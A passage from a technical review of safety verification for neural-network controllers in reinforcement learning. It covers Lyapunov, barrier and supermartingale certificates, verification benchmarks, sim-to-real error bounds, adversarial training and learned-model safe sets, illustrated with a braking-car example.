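Jouret, Saoud and Olaru (2023), in *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers*, avoid the finite horizon by using Nagumo's condition. For linear dynamics and a piecewise linear controller, which includes ReLU networks, they show that checking a small subset of a set's boundary points is enough to prove the set invariant.

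### Lyapunov and barrier functions for a fixed policy

A certificate is a function whose properties imply safety. The verifier checks them over a single step of the dynamics, so no error accumulates from step to step. One kind is a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at an equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and falls along every trajectory. In the version that Li and colleagues give for discrete time, the engineer chooses a box B, a level ρ and a rate κ between 0 and 1. For every state s in B, with next state s′, the verifier must prove that

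V(s) ≥ ρ, or both V(s′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(s) and s′ is in B.

Let S be the set of states in B where V < ρ. From any state in S, the next state is in B and has a value below ρ, so it is also in S. If S contains no failure state, the policy never reaches one when it starts in S. The condition allows V(s) ≥ ρ as an option because the verifier works on boxes, whereas S can have any shape. Without this option, V would have to decrease even in the corners of the box, where it often does not.

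V can also be a neural network. The verifier treats V, the policy and the dynamics as a single calculation and bounds the result, splitting the box where necessary. Close to the equilibrium, V and its decrease both approach zero, so even slightly loose bounds make the proof fail. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers* (2025) therefore leaves out a small region where V is below a second, lower level. Li and colleagues' continuous-time theorem for this case still shows that every trajectory from the larger set enters the small region and stays there.

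Barrier functions also work for a fixed policy. For the car, the barrier condition becomes

π(d, v) ≤ −5 + 5α(d − v²/10)/v.

A control barrier function filter enforces this limit on each action at run time. Without a filter, the verifier has to prove that the network respects the limit in every safe state where the car is moving. On the boundary of the maximal safe set, the limit is −5 m/s², so a network that brakes at 4.99 m/s² there fails. The smaller set d ≥ v²/8 is easier to certify because any braking of at least 4 m/s² is enough on its boundary. The proof then tolerates some inaccuracy in the network, but the certified car needs a distance of 12.5 m at 10 m/s instead of 10 m.

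Engineers usually find certificates by training a candidate, using a verifier to find states where it fails, and training again with those states included. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) describes verification as the main challenge for neural Lyapunov functions, because interval methods often give useless bounds over large regions and SMT solvers scale poorly. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers* replaces the SMT solver with α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, but reports that formal verification is still hard to scale to higher dimensions.

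### Supermartingales for random disturbances

If disturbances are random, a certificate may rise on some steps as long as it falls on average. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, use such a function, a reach-avoid supermartingale, to prove that a policy reaches a target without failing with probability at least p. The function V is never negative and has to satisfy three conditions:

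- V ≤ 1 at every starting state.
- V ≥ 1/(1 − p) at every failure state.
- From every state outside the target with V < 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V after the next step is at least ε lower, for some fixed ε > 0.

For p = 0.99, V must rise from at most 1 to at least 100 before the system can fail. Since V falls on average, the probability that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1/100. The system also cannot run forever without reaching the target, because V would have to keep falling by ε on average and would eventually become negative, which is impossible.

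The verifier checks the third condition on a grid of cells and uses a Lipschitz constant to cover the states in between. For p = 0.999999, V must reach a million at the failure states, which makes it so steep that the cells must be tiny. Badings and colleagues instead train the logarithm of V, which only has to reach 13.8.

The policies were networks with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, trained with PPO. On four two-dimensional tasks, the method proved a success probability of 99.9999% in an average of 42 to 175 seconds per task. One three-dimensional task took about seven and a half minutes to reach 99.9999%. Another reached 99.99%, but at least three of the ten runs at 99.9999% did not finish within 30 minutes. In four dimensions, the method proved 99.99% within 90 minutes in only five of ten runs. The search also adjusts the policy, so the certified network is not exactly the one that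 reinforcement learning produced.

About three million failure-free episodes would support the same figure of 99.9999%, but only as an average over starting states, whereas the certificate holds for each starting state. Both methods depend on knowing the distribution of the disturbances.

Finding the certificate might be easier if training already produced one. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is possible in principle. Suppose the reward is 1 in a target set that the policy never leaves once it enters, and 0 elsewhere. If the policy is certain to reach the target, its expected discounted return V rises on average as it gets closer. The function 1/(1 − γ) − V then falls on average and can serve as a certificate if the expected time to reach the target is bounded. The theorem covers continuous state spaces, but the experiments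 used a small grid world where the researchers could solve for V exactly. A critic network only approximates V, so a verifier would still have to check it.

### What current tools can prove

The ARCH competition compares closed-loop verification tools every year on the same benchmarks and hardware. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth round for neural-network controllers, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. The table shows how long three of the tools took to prove six of the properties.

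| Task | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | Decisions | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a safe distance from a braking car | 6 | 5 × 20 | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 30 | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | undecided |
| Navigation, set-based training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
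| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 50 | 33 s | 58 min | undecided |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 | undecided | no result | undecided |

The controllers in the competition had at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Verifiers can handle much larger networks in isolation, but verifying a controller is harder because the network and the dynamics interact repeatedly. The four tools solved nearly the same benchmarks in 2026 as in 2025, though JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them.

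The number of state variables is a poor predictor of how hard a system is to verify. CORA solved the twelve-dimensional quadrotor in half a minute, but nobody solved the four-dimensional docking task. Simulated dockings looked stable, yet CORA's reachable set "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the safety rule, a nonlinear speed limit that tightens as the spacecraft approaches. The rule also leaves very little margin at the start. At the nearest permitted starting position, the highest permitted starting speed is 0.396 m/s and the limit is 0.403 m/s, so even a small over-approximation exceeds the limit.

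Some proofs hold only for very small starting sets. JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor once the organisers' starting range for each of six variables was cut to a hundredth of its width. On a cart-and-pole task with 500 decisions, CORA succeeded with starting ranges 40% as wide as specified, or less than 3% of the original volume in four dimensions. CROWN-Reach verified the full starting set for the quadrotor by splitting it into 1,024 boxes.

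The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the network updates its action continuously instead of at fixed intervals. It found a violation for a pendulum controller that the other three tools proved correct. Both results can be right, because a proof for one update rate does not apply to another.

CLIPPER was tested on discrete-time versions of the 2025 benchmarks. Akinwande and colleagues report that it certified six of the eight instances whose requirements hold and computed reachable sets for the four whose requirements do not. It could not decide the quadrotor or the docking task. The next best tool, CORA, handled eight of the 12 instances. On a unicycle task, CLIPPER took 79 seconds, while two older tools that encode the problem for an integer-programming solver took 66 minutes and 4.5 hours.

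Sasaki and colleagues identify only the docking and navigation controllers as trained with reinforcement learning. Most of the others learned to imitate an existing controller. The competition is therefore better evidence about small neural controllers in general than about policies trained with reinforcement learning.

### Verification compared with filtering

A verified policy needs no extra component at run time. It does not have to solve an optimisation problem or simulate a backup policy before each action, and nothing overrides its decisions. The engineer does the reachability analysis before deployment and has to repeat it after any retraining, because the proof, unlike a filter's, applies only to one particular set of weights. A certificate may still hold after a small change in the policy, but the verifier has to recheck it. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled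 Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) looks at repairing certificates locally at deployment.

When a policy is almost safe, a filter corrects the few unsafe actions, while a verifier returns a counterexample or runs out of time. The engineer then has to change the policy without knowing whether the next one will pass.

Training can make verification more likely to succeed. The second navigation controller in the table learned from whole sets of nearby states instead of single states, which makes the network less sensitive to small differences in state. CORA then needed 2.3 seconds instead of 412, and CROWN-Reach needed 25 boxes instead of 640.

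An engineer can also verify a small, simple policy and use it to protect a larger one. If a certificate proves that the small policy keeps the system in a safe set S, then S can be the base set of a backup-based filter, with the small policy controlling the system inside S. The engineer can then retrain the large policy without a new proof, but the system again needs a filter while it runs.

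## Bounding the difference between simulator and real system

Safety filters and verified networks come with proofs about a model. If the real machine behaves differently, a controller can be provably safe in the model and still crash. Suppose the model of the braking car assumes brakes of 5 m/s², but the real brakes deliver only 4 m/s². According to the model, a car 10 m from the wall at 10 m/s can just stop. In reality it hits the wall at

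√(10² − 2 × 4 × 10) = √20 ≈ 4.5 m/s,

even if it brakes fully from that moment on.

Much smaller errors also cause a collision. A car that starts to brake at the edge of the maximal safe set hits the wall at v√(1 − b/5), where v is its speed when braking starts and b is its actual deceleration. At 10 m/s, brakes that are 2% too weak lead to an impact at 1.4 m/s. The filter measures the car's distance and speed again at every step, but it cannot prevent the collision because the car is already braking as hard as it can.

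An engineer who knows only that the brakes deliver between 4 and 5 m/s² can design for the weakest case, as in the game against a disturbance. Stopping from 10 m/s at 4 m/s² takes 12.5 m, so a car that keeps this distance clear ahead is safe for any braking in the range, even if the braking varies during the stop.

### Adding a disturbance bound

The same step works for any machine. The engineer adds a disturbance to the model, chooses a set D large enough to cover the model's errors, and computes a robust control invariant set C. From each state in C, at least one action keeps the next state in C for every disturbance in D. The induction proof then applies to the real machine if, for every state in C and every action the filter allows there, the machine's next state is among those the model predicts. The proof still holds if the model is badly wrong about a car skidding sideways, as long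 as C contains no such states.

A larger D makes the proof valid for more machines, but it shrinks the safe set. For the car at 10 m/s, the required distance grows as follows:

| Largest possible loss of braking (m/s²) | Weakest braking (m/s²) | Distance needed (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 25.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 50.0 |
| 4.5 | 0.5 | 100.0 |

If the loss can reach 5 m/s², the brakes may not slow the car at all, so only a car at rest is safe. If it can exceed 5 m/s², as on a slope too steep for the brakes to hold the car, even a parked car may roll into the wall, so the safe set is empty.

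The form of the bound matters as well as its size. Suppose the engineer bounds the error in the predicted position at 1 cm per 0.1-second step in every state. A car parked 10 m from the wall could then creep 1 cm closer at each step and reach the wall after 100 seconds. Since its brakes cannot drive it backwards, no state is safe, and a smaller bound would only delay the collision. A bound on the braking avoids this problem because weak brakes have no effect on a car parked on a flat road. Engineers therefore try to put the uncertainty where it physically arises, or let the bound depend on the state and the action.

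### Fitting the bound to recordings

Some bounds come from physical knowledge, such as the friction of the most worn tyre on the wettest road that the engineer intends to allow. Others come from measurements. Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, look for the smallest uncertainty that explains everything they have recorded. Each test case m consists of a starting state, a sequence of actions and the measured outputs yₘ(t). The model gives a reachable set Rₘ(t) for the same starting state and actions, and it is reachset conformant if

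yₘ(t) is in Rₘ(t) for every test m and every time t.

Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a linear model with two unknown sets, one for disturbances to the motion and one for measurement errors. Describe both as zonotopes whose generators have fixed directions but unknown lengths, and whose centres are also unknown.
2. For each test, predict the outputs without any disturbance and subtract the prediction from the measurements.
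3. Find the centres and lengths that make the reachable sets as small as possible while still containing all the remaining differences.
4. Optimise a controller together with the two sets, run the robot with it, and check whether the new measurements lie in the predicted sets. If they don't, add them to the data and repeat.

In a linear model, the effects of the disturbances add to the output. After the subtraction in step 2, the differences from all tests therefore have to fit into the same sets. The size of these sets and the conditions for containing a point are linear in the unknown centres and lengths, so step 3 is a linear program, which can be solved to optimality. If the engineer also fits the model's coefficients, the problem is no longer linear, and a solver may return a set that is larger than necessary.

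Liu and colleagues compute reachable sets that are slightly too small for the fit in step 3 and slightly too large for verifying a controller. The fit needs the opposite error from verification because a set larger than the model's true reachable set could contain a measurement that the model cannot produce, and the fit would then accept too small an uncertainty.

They applied the method to an industrial arm with six joints. From 33 minutes of motion, sampled every 4 milliseconds, they obtained 497,880 test cases per joint by treating each sample as the start of a new test. The simplest model of the first joint needed an uncertainty of ±2.2 rad/s² in the acceleration. A model that included the communication delay and the algorithm that estimates the joint's velocity needed only ±0.76 rad/s². A more detailed model thus makes D smaller but has more state variables.

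### Why past data cannot prove the bound

All of these models contained every recorded measurement. But when Liu and colleagues optimised controllers for the models without the delay, the real robot became unstable. The recordings came from a moderate controller with a natural frequency (a parameter that sets how strongly it reacts to errors) of 20. For the first joint, optimising with the simplest model gave a natural frequency of 100, while the most detailed model gave about 19. The aggressive controller revealed effects of the delay that were barely visible in the old data. With the new data included, the required uncertainty was so large that no controller met the constraints.

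Half a million test cases didn't prevent this because they were overlapping pieces of the same half hour. Liu and colleagues also point out that reachset conformance does not guarantee that the real machine is stable when the model is. Their best remedy was to model the delay, which requires someone to suspect that the delay matters.

Tang and Althoff (2024), in *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, tested more directly how far a fitted model holds beyond the data it was fitted to. Their robots press a tool onto a hard surface, so the model has to switch between free motion and contact. The method fits an uncertainty set to each mode and another to the moment of impact, where a small timing error causes a large force error.

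They fitted the model to ten runs, five at an impact speed of 0.1 m/s and five at 0.2 m/s. The model contained all measurements from 15 new runs at three speeds in between. It failed to contain the measurements at 0.25 m/s, because the stronger impact tilted the robot's mounting, which had not happened in the fitted runs. Adding one run at 0.25 m/s gave a model that contained the measurements at 0.225 and 0.25 m/s. When they instead added one run of a second, quite different robot, the model contained most of that robot's measurements, but the robot's position was briefly outside the predicted set by up to 0.2 mm.

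These results make reachset conformance a good way to reduce testing, but a model that contains past measurements may not contain future ones. Suppose ten tests of the car's brakes give decelerations between 4.2 and 4.9 m/s². The smallest conformant range is 4.2–4.9 m/s², so the model predicts that the car needs up to 11.9 m to stop from 10 m/s. If the tests are independent and conditions do not change, the eleventh test has a 1 in 11 chance of being the weakest so far. This probability no longer applies if conditions do change, for example because it starts to rain. If the brakes deliver only 4.1 m/s², a car certified to stop within 11.9 m hits the wall at 1.5 m/s.

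An engineer can widen the fitted range to allow for this, but the data do not determine by how much.

### Measuring the gap by random sampling

A probabilistic version of the bound requires fewer assumptions. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, draw N pairs of a state and an action independently at random, carry out each action on the real robot, and measure how far the resulting state is from the model's prediction. Let Λ be the largest of these N errors. Then, with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ,

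P(error ≤ Λ) ≥ 1 − ε

for a new pair drawn in the same way. This is the same arithmetic as for N episodes without a failure, and it needs no Lipschitz bound or knowledge of the dynamics.

They tested it on a four-legged robot and on small wheeled robots in the Robotarium, a Georgia Tech laboratory that researchers can use remotely. They described both kinds of robot with the same simple model, a vehicle that drives forwards and turns. For the wheeled robots, 600 samples gave a bound of Λ = 0.198 on an error that combines position and heading. With 95% confidence, at least 99.5% of errors are below this bound, and a check against 2,400 samples agreed. For the quadruped they took only 100 samples, which support a bound that covers at least 97% of errors.

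They then added random disturbances of size up to Λ to the model and tried controllers in simulated obstacle courses until they found ones that succeeded with at least 99% probability, again with 95% confidence. On hardware, these controllers completed all 40 runs with the wheeled robots and all 10 with the quadruped, without tuning.

The theorem covers a single prediction, but a run can last 200 steps. If errors were independent across steps, the chance that all 200 stayed below Λ would be 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. Exceeding Λ once need not cause a crash, but it invalidates a proof that relies on the bound at every step. The samples also came from random waypoints and commands, so they may include few of the states and actions that occur when a controller swerves around obstacles.

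A further gap arises because the simulation draws each disturbance at random from the range Λ allows, so errors in different directions tend to cancel. Suppose the car's braking is uncertain by 1 m/s², and the simulation draws a new value between 4 and 6 m/s² every 0.1 seconds. Over a two-second stop, the average is almost always between 4.6 and 5.4 m/s². Real brakes that always deliver 4 m/s² satisfy the bound, but the simulation practically never tests a stop that weak. A robust invariant set covers such brakes because it is computed assuming the worst disturbance at every step.

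The hardware runs are encouraging but few. By themselves, 40 successes show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 7%, and 10 successes that it is below about 26%.

### The simulation-gap function

A single bound Λ must cover the state and action with the largest error, so it is too large everywhere else. *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2024) replaces it with a simulation-gap function γ(s, a), which gives a separate bound for each state and action. The paper compares a model written as simple equations, which is used to design the controller, with a detailed physics simulator.

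Their method runs the simulator and the real system from sampled states, chosen so that every state is within ε of a sample. It fits a gap function that is at least as large as the difference between the two at each sample, and adds a Lipschitz term to cover the states in between. For a pendulum, reducing ε from 0.011 to 0.0022 lowered the largest bound on the error in angular speed from 0.203 to 0.056. A controller designed without the gap function broke the pendulum's limits in the simulator. One designed with it kept within them, but could do so from fewer starting states.

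The paper describes its bounds as having "100% correctness guarantees", but these guarantees depend on Lipschitz constants that the method estimates from a finite number of samples. These estimates can miss a sudden change between samples, such as brakes that fail at one exact distance and speed. The guarantees also assume a deterministic simulator.

In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) ran the earlier controller for a small wheeled robot 1,000 times from the same starting position in Gazebo, a robot simulator, with random variation in the sensors and motors. The robot hit an obstacle in 44 of the runs.

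Their new gap function bounds the difference between the equation model f and the simulator's average next state. If w stands for the simulator's randomness and i for one of the state variables, the bound is

|E[f̂ᵢ(s, a, w)] − fᵢ(s, a)| ≤ γᵢ(s, a),

where f̂ is the simulator and

γᵢ(s, a) = qᵢ · pᵢ(s, a) + Lᵢε + δ.

The functions pᵢ are chosen in advance, for example as polynomials, and a convex program finds the coefficients qᵢ. Lᵢ is a sum of Lipschitz constants for the model, the simulator's average and the fitted function. The last term, δ, allows for error in estimating the true average from n simulations at each sampled state and action.

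This estimation error depends on how much the simulator's results vary, and the method assumes a known bound M on their variance. By Chebyshev's inequality, the average of n simulations differs from the true average by more than δ with probability at most M/(nδ²). The proof applies this inequality twice, the second time with 2M, to cover states between the samples.

With a controller based on the new function, none of 1,000 runs ended in a collision. By the rule of three, this puts the collision rate from that starting position below about 0.3%. Part of the improvement may come from a wider margin, since the bound on the position error is now about 11 cm per step, up from about 6 cm in the 2024 paper's experiment with the same type of robot.

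The theorem supports much less than these runs suggest, because a bound on the average does not limit individual outcomes. If the car's brakes deliver 4 m/s² on half of all days and 6 m/s² on the others, their average equals the model's 5 m/s² and the gap is zero. Yet a car that starts braking 10 m from the wall at 10 m/s crashes on every day its brakes deliver only 4 m/s². Sangeerth and colleagues therefore claim safety only for the expected trajectory and leave individual trajectories to future work. Even that claim requires more than a bound on one step, because when the dynamics are nonlinear, the average of many trajectories generally differs from the trajectory that the average dynamics would produce.

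The paper also reports a 95.95% guarantee that the robot's expected trajectory meets its goal. Its proof applies Chebyshev's inequality to one state and action at a time, so the figure does not establish that the bound holds for all of them at once. The published constants do not give this figure either. For each position coordinate, M = 0.007, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.01 give an error probability of 0.07 in the first application of the inequality, but the paper reports 0.0028. Recalculating all the terms this way lowers the guarantee to about 57%, though more simulations per sample would raise it.

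The 11 cm bound is also very loose for a robot that moves at most 1 cm per 0.01-second step. If errors of that size occurred at every step in the worst direction, no controller could keep the robot away from the obstacles. The paper omits the details of the controller's design, so it does not explain how the controller handles such a loose bound.

Both gap functions compare equations with a simulator. To apply the result to a real robot, Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the simulator is close to reality, which is what someone deploying a policy trained in simulation needs to establish. They suggest measuring the gap with real data as a next step. This would require many more real experiments than the sampling approach of Akella and colleagues, because the data must cover the whole state space. Even in simulation, collecting the data for a robot with three state variables took 8.7 hours.

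### Domain randomisation

Most people who transfer policies from simulators to robots do not compute a bound on the difference between the two. In domain randomisation, the simulator draws new physical parameters, such as friction, mass or motor strength, for each episode, and a single policy must work for all of them. Users of this method hope that the real machine will behave like one of the simulated ones.

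This makes policies more robust. But as Han and Feng (2026) note in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, it gives no explicit safety guarantee, and training can become unstable if the variation is too large. Training maximises an average over the simulated machines. Suppose each episode draws the car's braking uniformly between 4 and 5 m/s². A policy that starts to brake 12.2 m from the wall at 10 m/s crashes whenever the braking is below 4.1 m/s², which is about one episode in ten. Whether training removes these crashes depends on the penalty for a crash and the reward for arriving sooner. The robust safe set for the same range requires the car to start braking at least 12.5 m from the wall, regardless of how likely weak brakes are.

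Failure-free episodes in the randomised simulator can still bound the average crash rate over the range of simulated parameters. But the real car has one particular set of brakes, and if they are at the weak end of that range, the bound may not hold for that car.

Han and Feng criticise worst-case training methods as often too conservative. If the car can brake harder than 4 m/s², a policy built for 4 m/s² always stops earlier than it needs to. Han and Feng instead estimate the properties of the real machine from its first few movements. Their policy is cautious while this estimate is poor and takes more risk as the estimate improves. They prove that a policy without such an estimate loses performance when two machines require different actions in the same state, however much data it trains on. However, their safety requirement only limits expected cost.

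### Training against an adversary

Random parameters rarely produce the worst combination of disturbances, so several methods train a second network to look for it. They build on Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which treats the disturbance as an opponent in a game. In ISAACS (2023), one network controls the robot and is trained to keep its safety margin high, while another is trained to choose disturbances within the bound that lower the margin. Gameplay filters use such a pair while the robot operates, with the control network as the fallback policy. Before accepting the task policy's action, the filter simulates the fallback policy against the disturbance network and checks that the robot stays safe.

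The simulated run shows only that the fallback withstands this particular opponent. It would prove that the fallback withstands every disturbance in D only if the opponent were known to play optimally, and training does not ensure that.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, combine adversarial training with barrier functions. Their critic network learns Q(s, a, d), the worst safety margin from now on if the controller takes action a, the disturbance is d, and both sides play optimally afterwards. The filter picks the action closest to the task policy's proposal that satisfies

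min over d in D of Q(s, a, d) ≥ β(V(s)),

where V is the safety value function and β limits how quickly the margin may shrink, as in the discrete-time barrier condition. Because Q already contains the effect of the dynamics, the filter needs no equations for them, and a black-box simulator is enough for training.

The paper proves that, with the exact Q and V, this condition always has a solution in the maximal safe set and keeps the system there for every disturbance in D. In practice, both functions are neural networks, and another network estimates the worst disturbance so that the filter does not have to search for it. The paper acknowledges that the guarantee does not carry over directly to these approximations.

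In the main test, a simulated quadruped with 36 state variables had to walk forwards while an adversary pushed its body with up to 50 newtons. Over 50 trials, the robot stayed safe in 100% with the new filter, 38% with a filter that switches to the fallback at the last moment, and 16% without a filter. Switching at the last moment leaves no room for errors in the learned values, which may explain much of the difference between the two filters. The adversary was the same network that the new filter uses to predict disturbances. Against that adversary, 50 successes put the failure rate below about 6% with 95% confidence, but an adversary trained to defeat the new filter could cause more failures.

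Another experiment in the same paper shows that a filter can pass a stress test even when its barrier function is invalid. For an inverted pendulum, the researchers compared their filter with two others, one of which used a barrier function that is invalid because it ignores the limit on the motor. They computed the worst disturbance against each filter on a grid and ran 20 trajectories from near the edge of each safe set. All three filters passed every run.

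The group has since applied the approach to a harder task in *Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), where a quadruped has to jump across a 25 cm gap and stay upright on the other side. A filter that only avoids falls tends to keep the robot from jumping, and one that only aims for the far side may let it land in a position that leads to a fall. The new filter first learns which states on the far side allow the robot to stay safe indefinitely. It then learns how to reach those states and treats all other landing states as failures.

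With an adversary pushing it with up to 30 newtons of force, the robot crossed the gap and stayed safe in 86.9% of 1,000 simulated episodes. Some of the 131 failed episodes may have started in states from which no controller could succeed. A filter designed only to reach the far side succeeded in 63.3% of episodes, and one designed only to prevent falls succeeded in 0.7%. The paper again proves a hard guarantee for exact value functions but says that it does not automatically extend to learned ones.

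The filter also got a real Unitree Go2 across the gap. The researchers included the pushes in training partly to compensate for differences between the simulator and the robot. One successful jump suggests that this helped, but it does not show that those differences never have a worse effect than a 30-newton push. A motor delay or softer ground may have effects that no such push reproduces.

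## Safe sets computed from learned models

An error bound requires a model. If no equations exist for the machine, as with a robot arm that handles soft food, an engineer has to estimate the transition model from data and then decide how far to trust the estimate. Data alone cannot determine how far, so each method adds an assumption, such as that the dynamics vary smoothly or that future runs resemble past ones.

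### The confidence band of a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Given measurements of an unknown function, it provides an estimate and a standard deviation for every input, including those without measurements.

Suppose the unknown function is the braking of the car at each speed. Before any test, the engineer expects 5 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.5, and expects similar braking at speeds that differ by much less than 5 m/s. A kernel expresses this as the covariance between the braking at two speeds:

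k(v, v′) = 0.5² exp(−(v − v′)²/(2 × 5²)).

One test at 10 m/s then measures 4.6 m/s², with a sensor error of about 0.1. The estimate m and the standard deviation s become

m(v) = 5 + (4.6 − 5) k(v, 10)/(k(10, 10) + 0.1²),

s(v)² = k(v, v) − k(v, 10)²/(k(10, 10) + 0.1²).

| Speed (m/s) | Estimated braking (m/s²) | Band of two standard deviations (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.62 | 4.42 to 4.81 |
| 12 | 4.64 | 4.22 to 5.07 |
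| 20 | 4.95 | 3.96 to 5.94 |

The band is narrow near the test, but at 20 m/s it is almost as wide as the earlier band of 4 to 6 m/s².

The engineer chose the kernel, which determines over what range of speeds each measurement affects the estimate. If the brakes overheat and fade abruptly above 11 m/s, the true value at 12 m/s can lie far below the band. A proof needs a band that contains the function at all speeds at once with probability 1 − δ. To get one, the usual theorems widen the band and assume a bound on the function's norm in the kernel's function space, which roughly limits how sharply the function can vary. The measurements cannot establish that bound, for the same reason that a log cannot rule out a brake failure at one exact speed and distance.

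Under this assumption, a learner can enlarge a safe region without leaving it. With braking of at least 4 m/s², the car needs at most 12.5 m to stop from 10 m/s. It can test its brakes at low speed and far from the wall, where even the weakest braking in the band would stop it in time. Each test narrows the band, so more states are provably safe and the car can run tests there too. Once the lower edge of the band is at least 4.4 m/s² at every speed up to 10 m/s, 11.4 m is enough to stop from that speed.

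Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017) developed this idea for reinforcement learning in *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*. They used a Lyapunov function to define the safe region, and trained a neural network policy on a simulated pendulum without the pendulum ever falling over. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2019) combined Gaussian processes with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*. They used a Gaussian process to bound the disturbances on a real quadrotor, and computed its safe set from that bound. The filter also checked the bound against new measurements in flight and became more conservative when the two did not match.

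### Recovery-based shielding

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) replaces the known model in model predictive shielding with a Gaussian process. The shield predicts each state of the recovery under a linear backup policy as a normal distribution, then converts that distribution into an ellipsoid of likely states. It accepts a proposed action if every ellipsoid lies in the safe region and the last one also lies in the base set. The task policy trains on short runs simulated with the Gaussian process, where failures do no harm.

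The ellipsoid formulas avoid much simulation. To confirm with 99% confidence that a recovery fails at most once in 10,000 attempts, a shield based on sampling would need to simulate about 46,000 recoveries without a failure before every action.

If the recovery fails with probability at most εₜ at step t, the probability of any failure in an episode is at most the sum of the εₜ. For an episode of 1,000 steps with εₜ = 0.0001, the probability of no failure is therefore at least 90%. The theorem assumes that the band is valid with probability 1 − δ and that the predicted states stay approximately normally distributed, although nonlinear dynamics generally distort a normal distribution.

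The ellipsoids are also smaller than the proof requires. Goodall sets their size with the formula for a single normal variable, which gives 3.72 standard deviations for εₜ = 0.0001. In four dimensions, an ellipsoid of that size contains about 99.2% of a normal distribution instead of 99.99%. The chance of crossing any one flat boundary at a given step is still about 0.01%, but a correct proof would have to sum this chance over all boundaries and all steps of the recovery.

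The tests covered ten simulated tasks, with proved safety probabilities between 90% and 99%. At the end of training, the shielded policies had no violations on any task in five runs each. They did have violations early in training, when a learner most needs protection and the Gaussian process did not yet have enough data to be well calibrated. On a physical machine, those violations would have been actual failures.

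The shield can also reduce the reward a policy earns. On a task that rewards a cart for moving at a target speed while it balances a pole, the shielded policy scored 30.7. Constrained policy optimization scored 152 but was safe in only 98% of episodes.

The tests used more knowledge of the dynamics than the method's description suggests. The method assumes a backup policy and an invariant set that are already proved safe. For most tasks, Goodall computed the set with the zonotope algorithm of Schäfer and colleagues, which requires a model of the dynamics. The largest test was Hopper, a one-legged robot with 11 observed variables. Its backup policy came from a linear approximation of the simulator, and the shield overrode the learned policy at every step. The robot stayed upright and earned the full reward for doing so, but it never hopped forward.

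### Reachable sets from held-out prediction errors

Conformal prediction, which can check a learned safe set by ranking simulated runs, can also turn a learned model's past errors into reachable sets. It needs no smoothness assumption. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, train a neural network to predict the next state and then proceed as follows:

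1. Run the policy on the real system from n random starting states that played no part in training the network.
2. Predict every run from its starting state alone, feeding each predicted state back into the network.
3. For each step t, sort the n prediction errors and take the one ranked (n + 1)(1 − αₜ), rounded up, as the radius ηₜ.
4. For a new starting state, draw a ball of radius ηₜ around each predicted state and check that no ball touches the failure set.

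At each step, the real state lies in its ball with probability at least 1 − αₜ. Setting αₜ = α/K covers all K steps with probability 1 − α. With α = 0.1, K = 50 and 1,000 runs, the radius at each step is the second-largest error. Beyond 100 steps this approach fails, because the radius would have to exceed all 1,000 recorded errors. Ma and colleagues also tried using each run's largest weighted error as a single score, but in most of their tests the two methods gave nearly the same result.

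The last part of the guarantee concerns the starting states. If m of N new starting states pass the check in step 4, the theorem gives a probability of staying safe for K steps of at least

(m/N − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) (1 − α)(1 − δ).

The experiments used N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Even if all 2,000 states pass, the bound is only 83%. A smaller α would raise this maximum but require larger balls, so more starting states would fail.

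The proof assumes that the balls cover the real run with probability 1 − α from every starting state. Conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over starting states, so the uncovered runs could all begin in states that passed the check. Allowing for this means subtracting α from the share of safe starting states instead of multiplying the share by 1 − α. The difference is small when nearly all states pass, but with α = 10%, a share of 50% falls to 40% instead of 45%.

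The guarantee also requires exchangeability, which means that swapping the new run with any recorded run would not change the probability of the data. This holds if the starting states come independently from one distribution and the policy and the machine stay the same. Further training breaks exchangeability because it changes the policy. If the recorded runs come from a policy that drives the car at 10 m/s, and more training produces one that drives at 15 m/s, the recorded errors don't cover braking from 15 m/s, where the learned model may be far less accurate. Ma and colleagues collect new runs with the latest policy throughout training, but the final guarantee needs calibration runs from the final policy. Adding a safety filter later can also break exchangeability, because the filter takes the machine through recoveries that the recorded runs may not contain.

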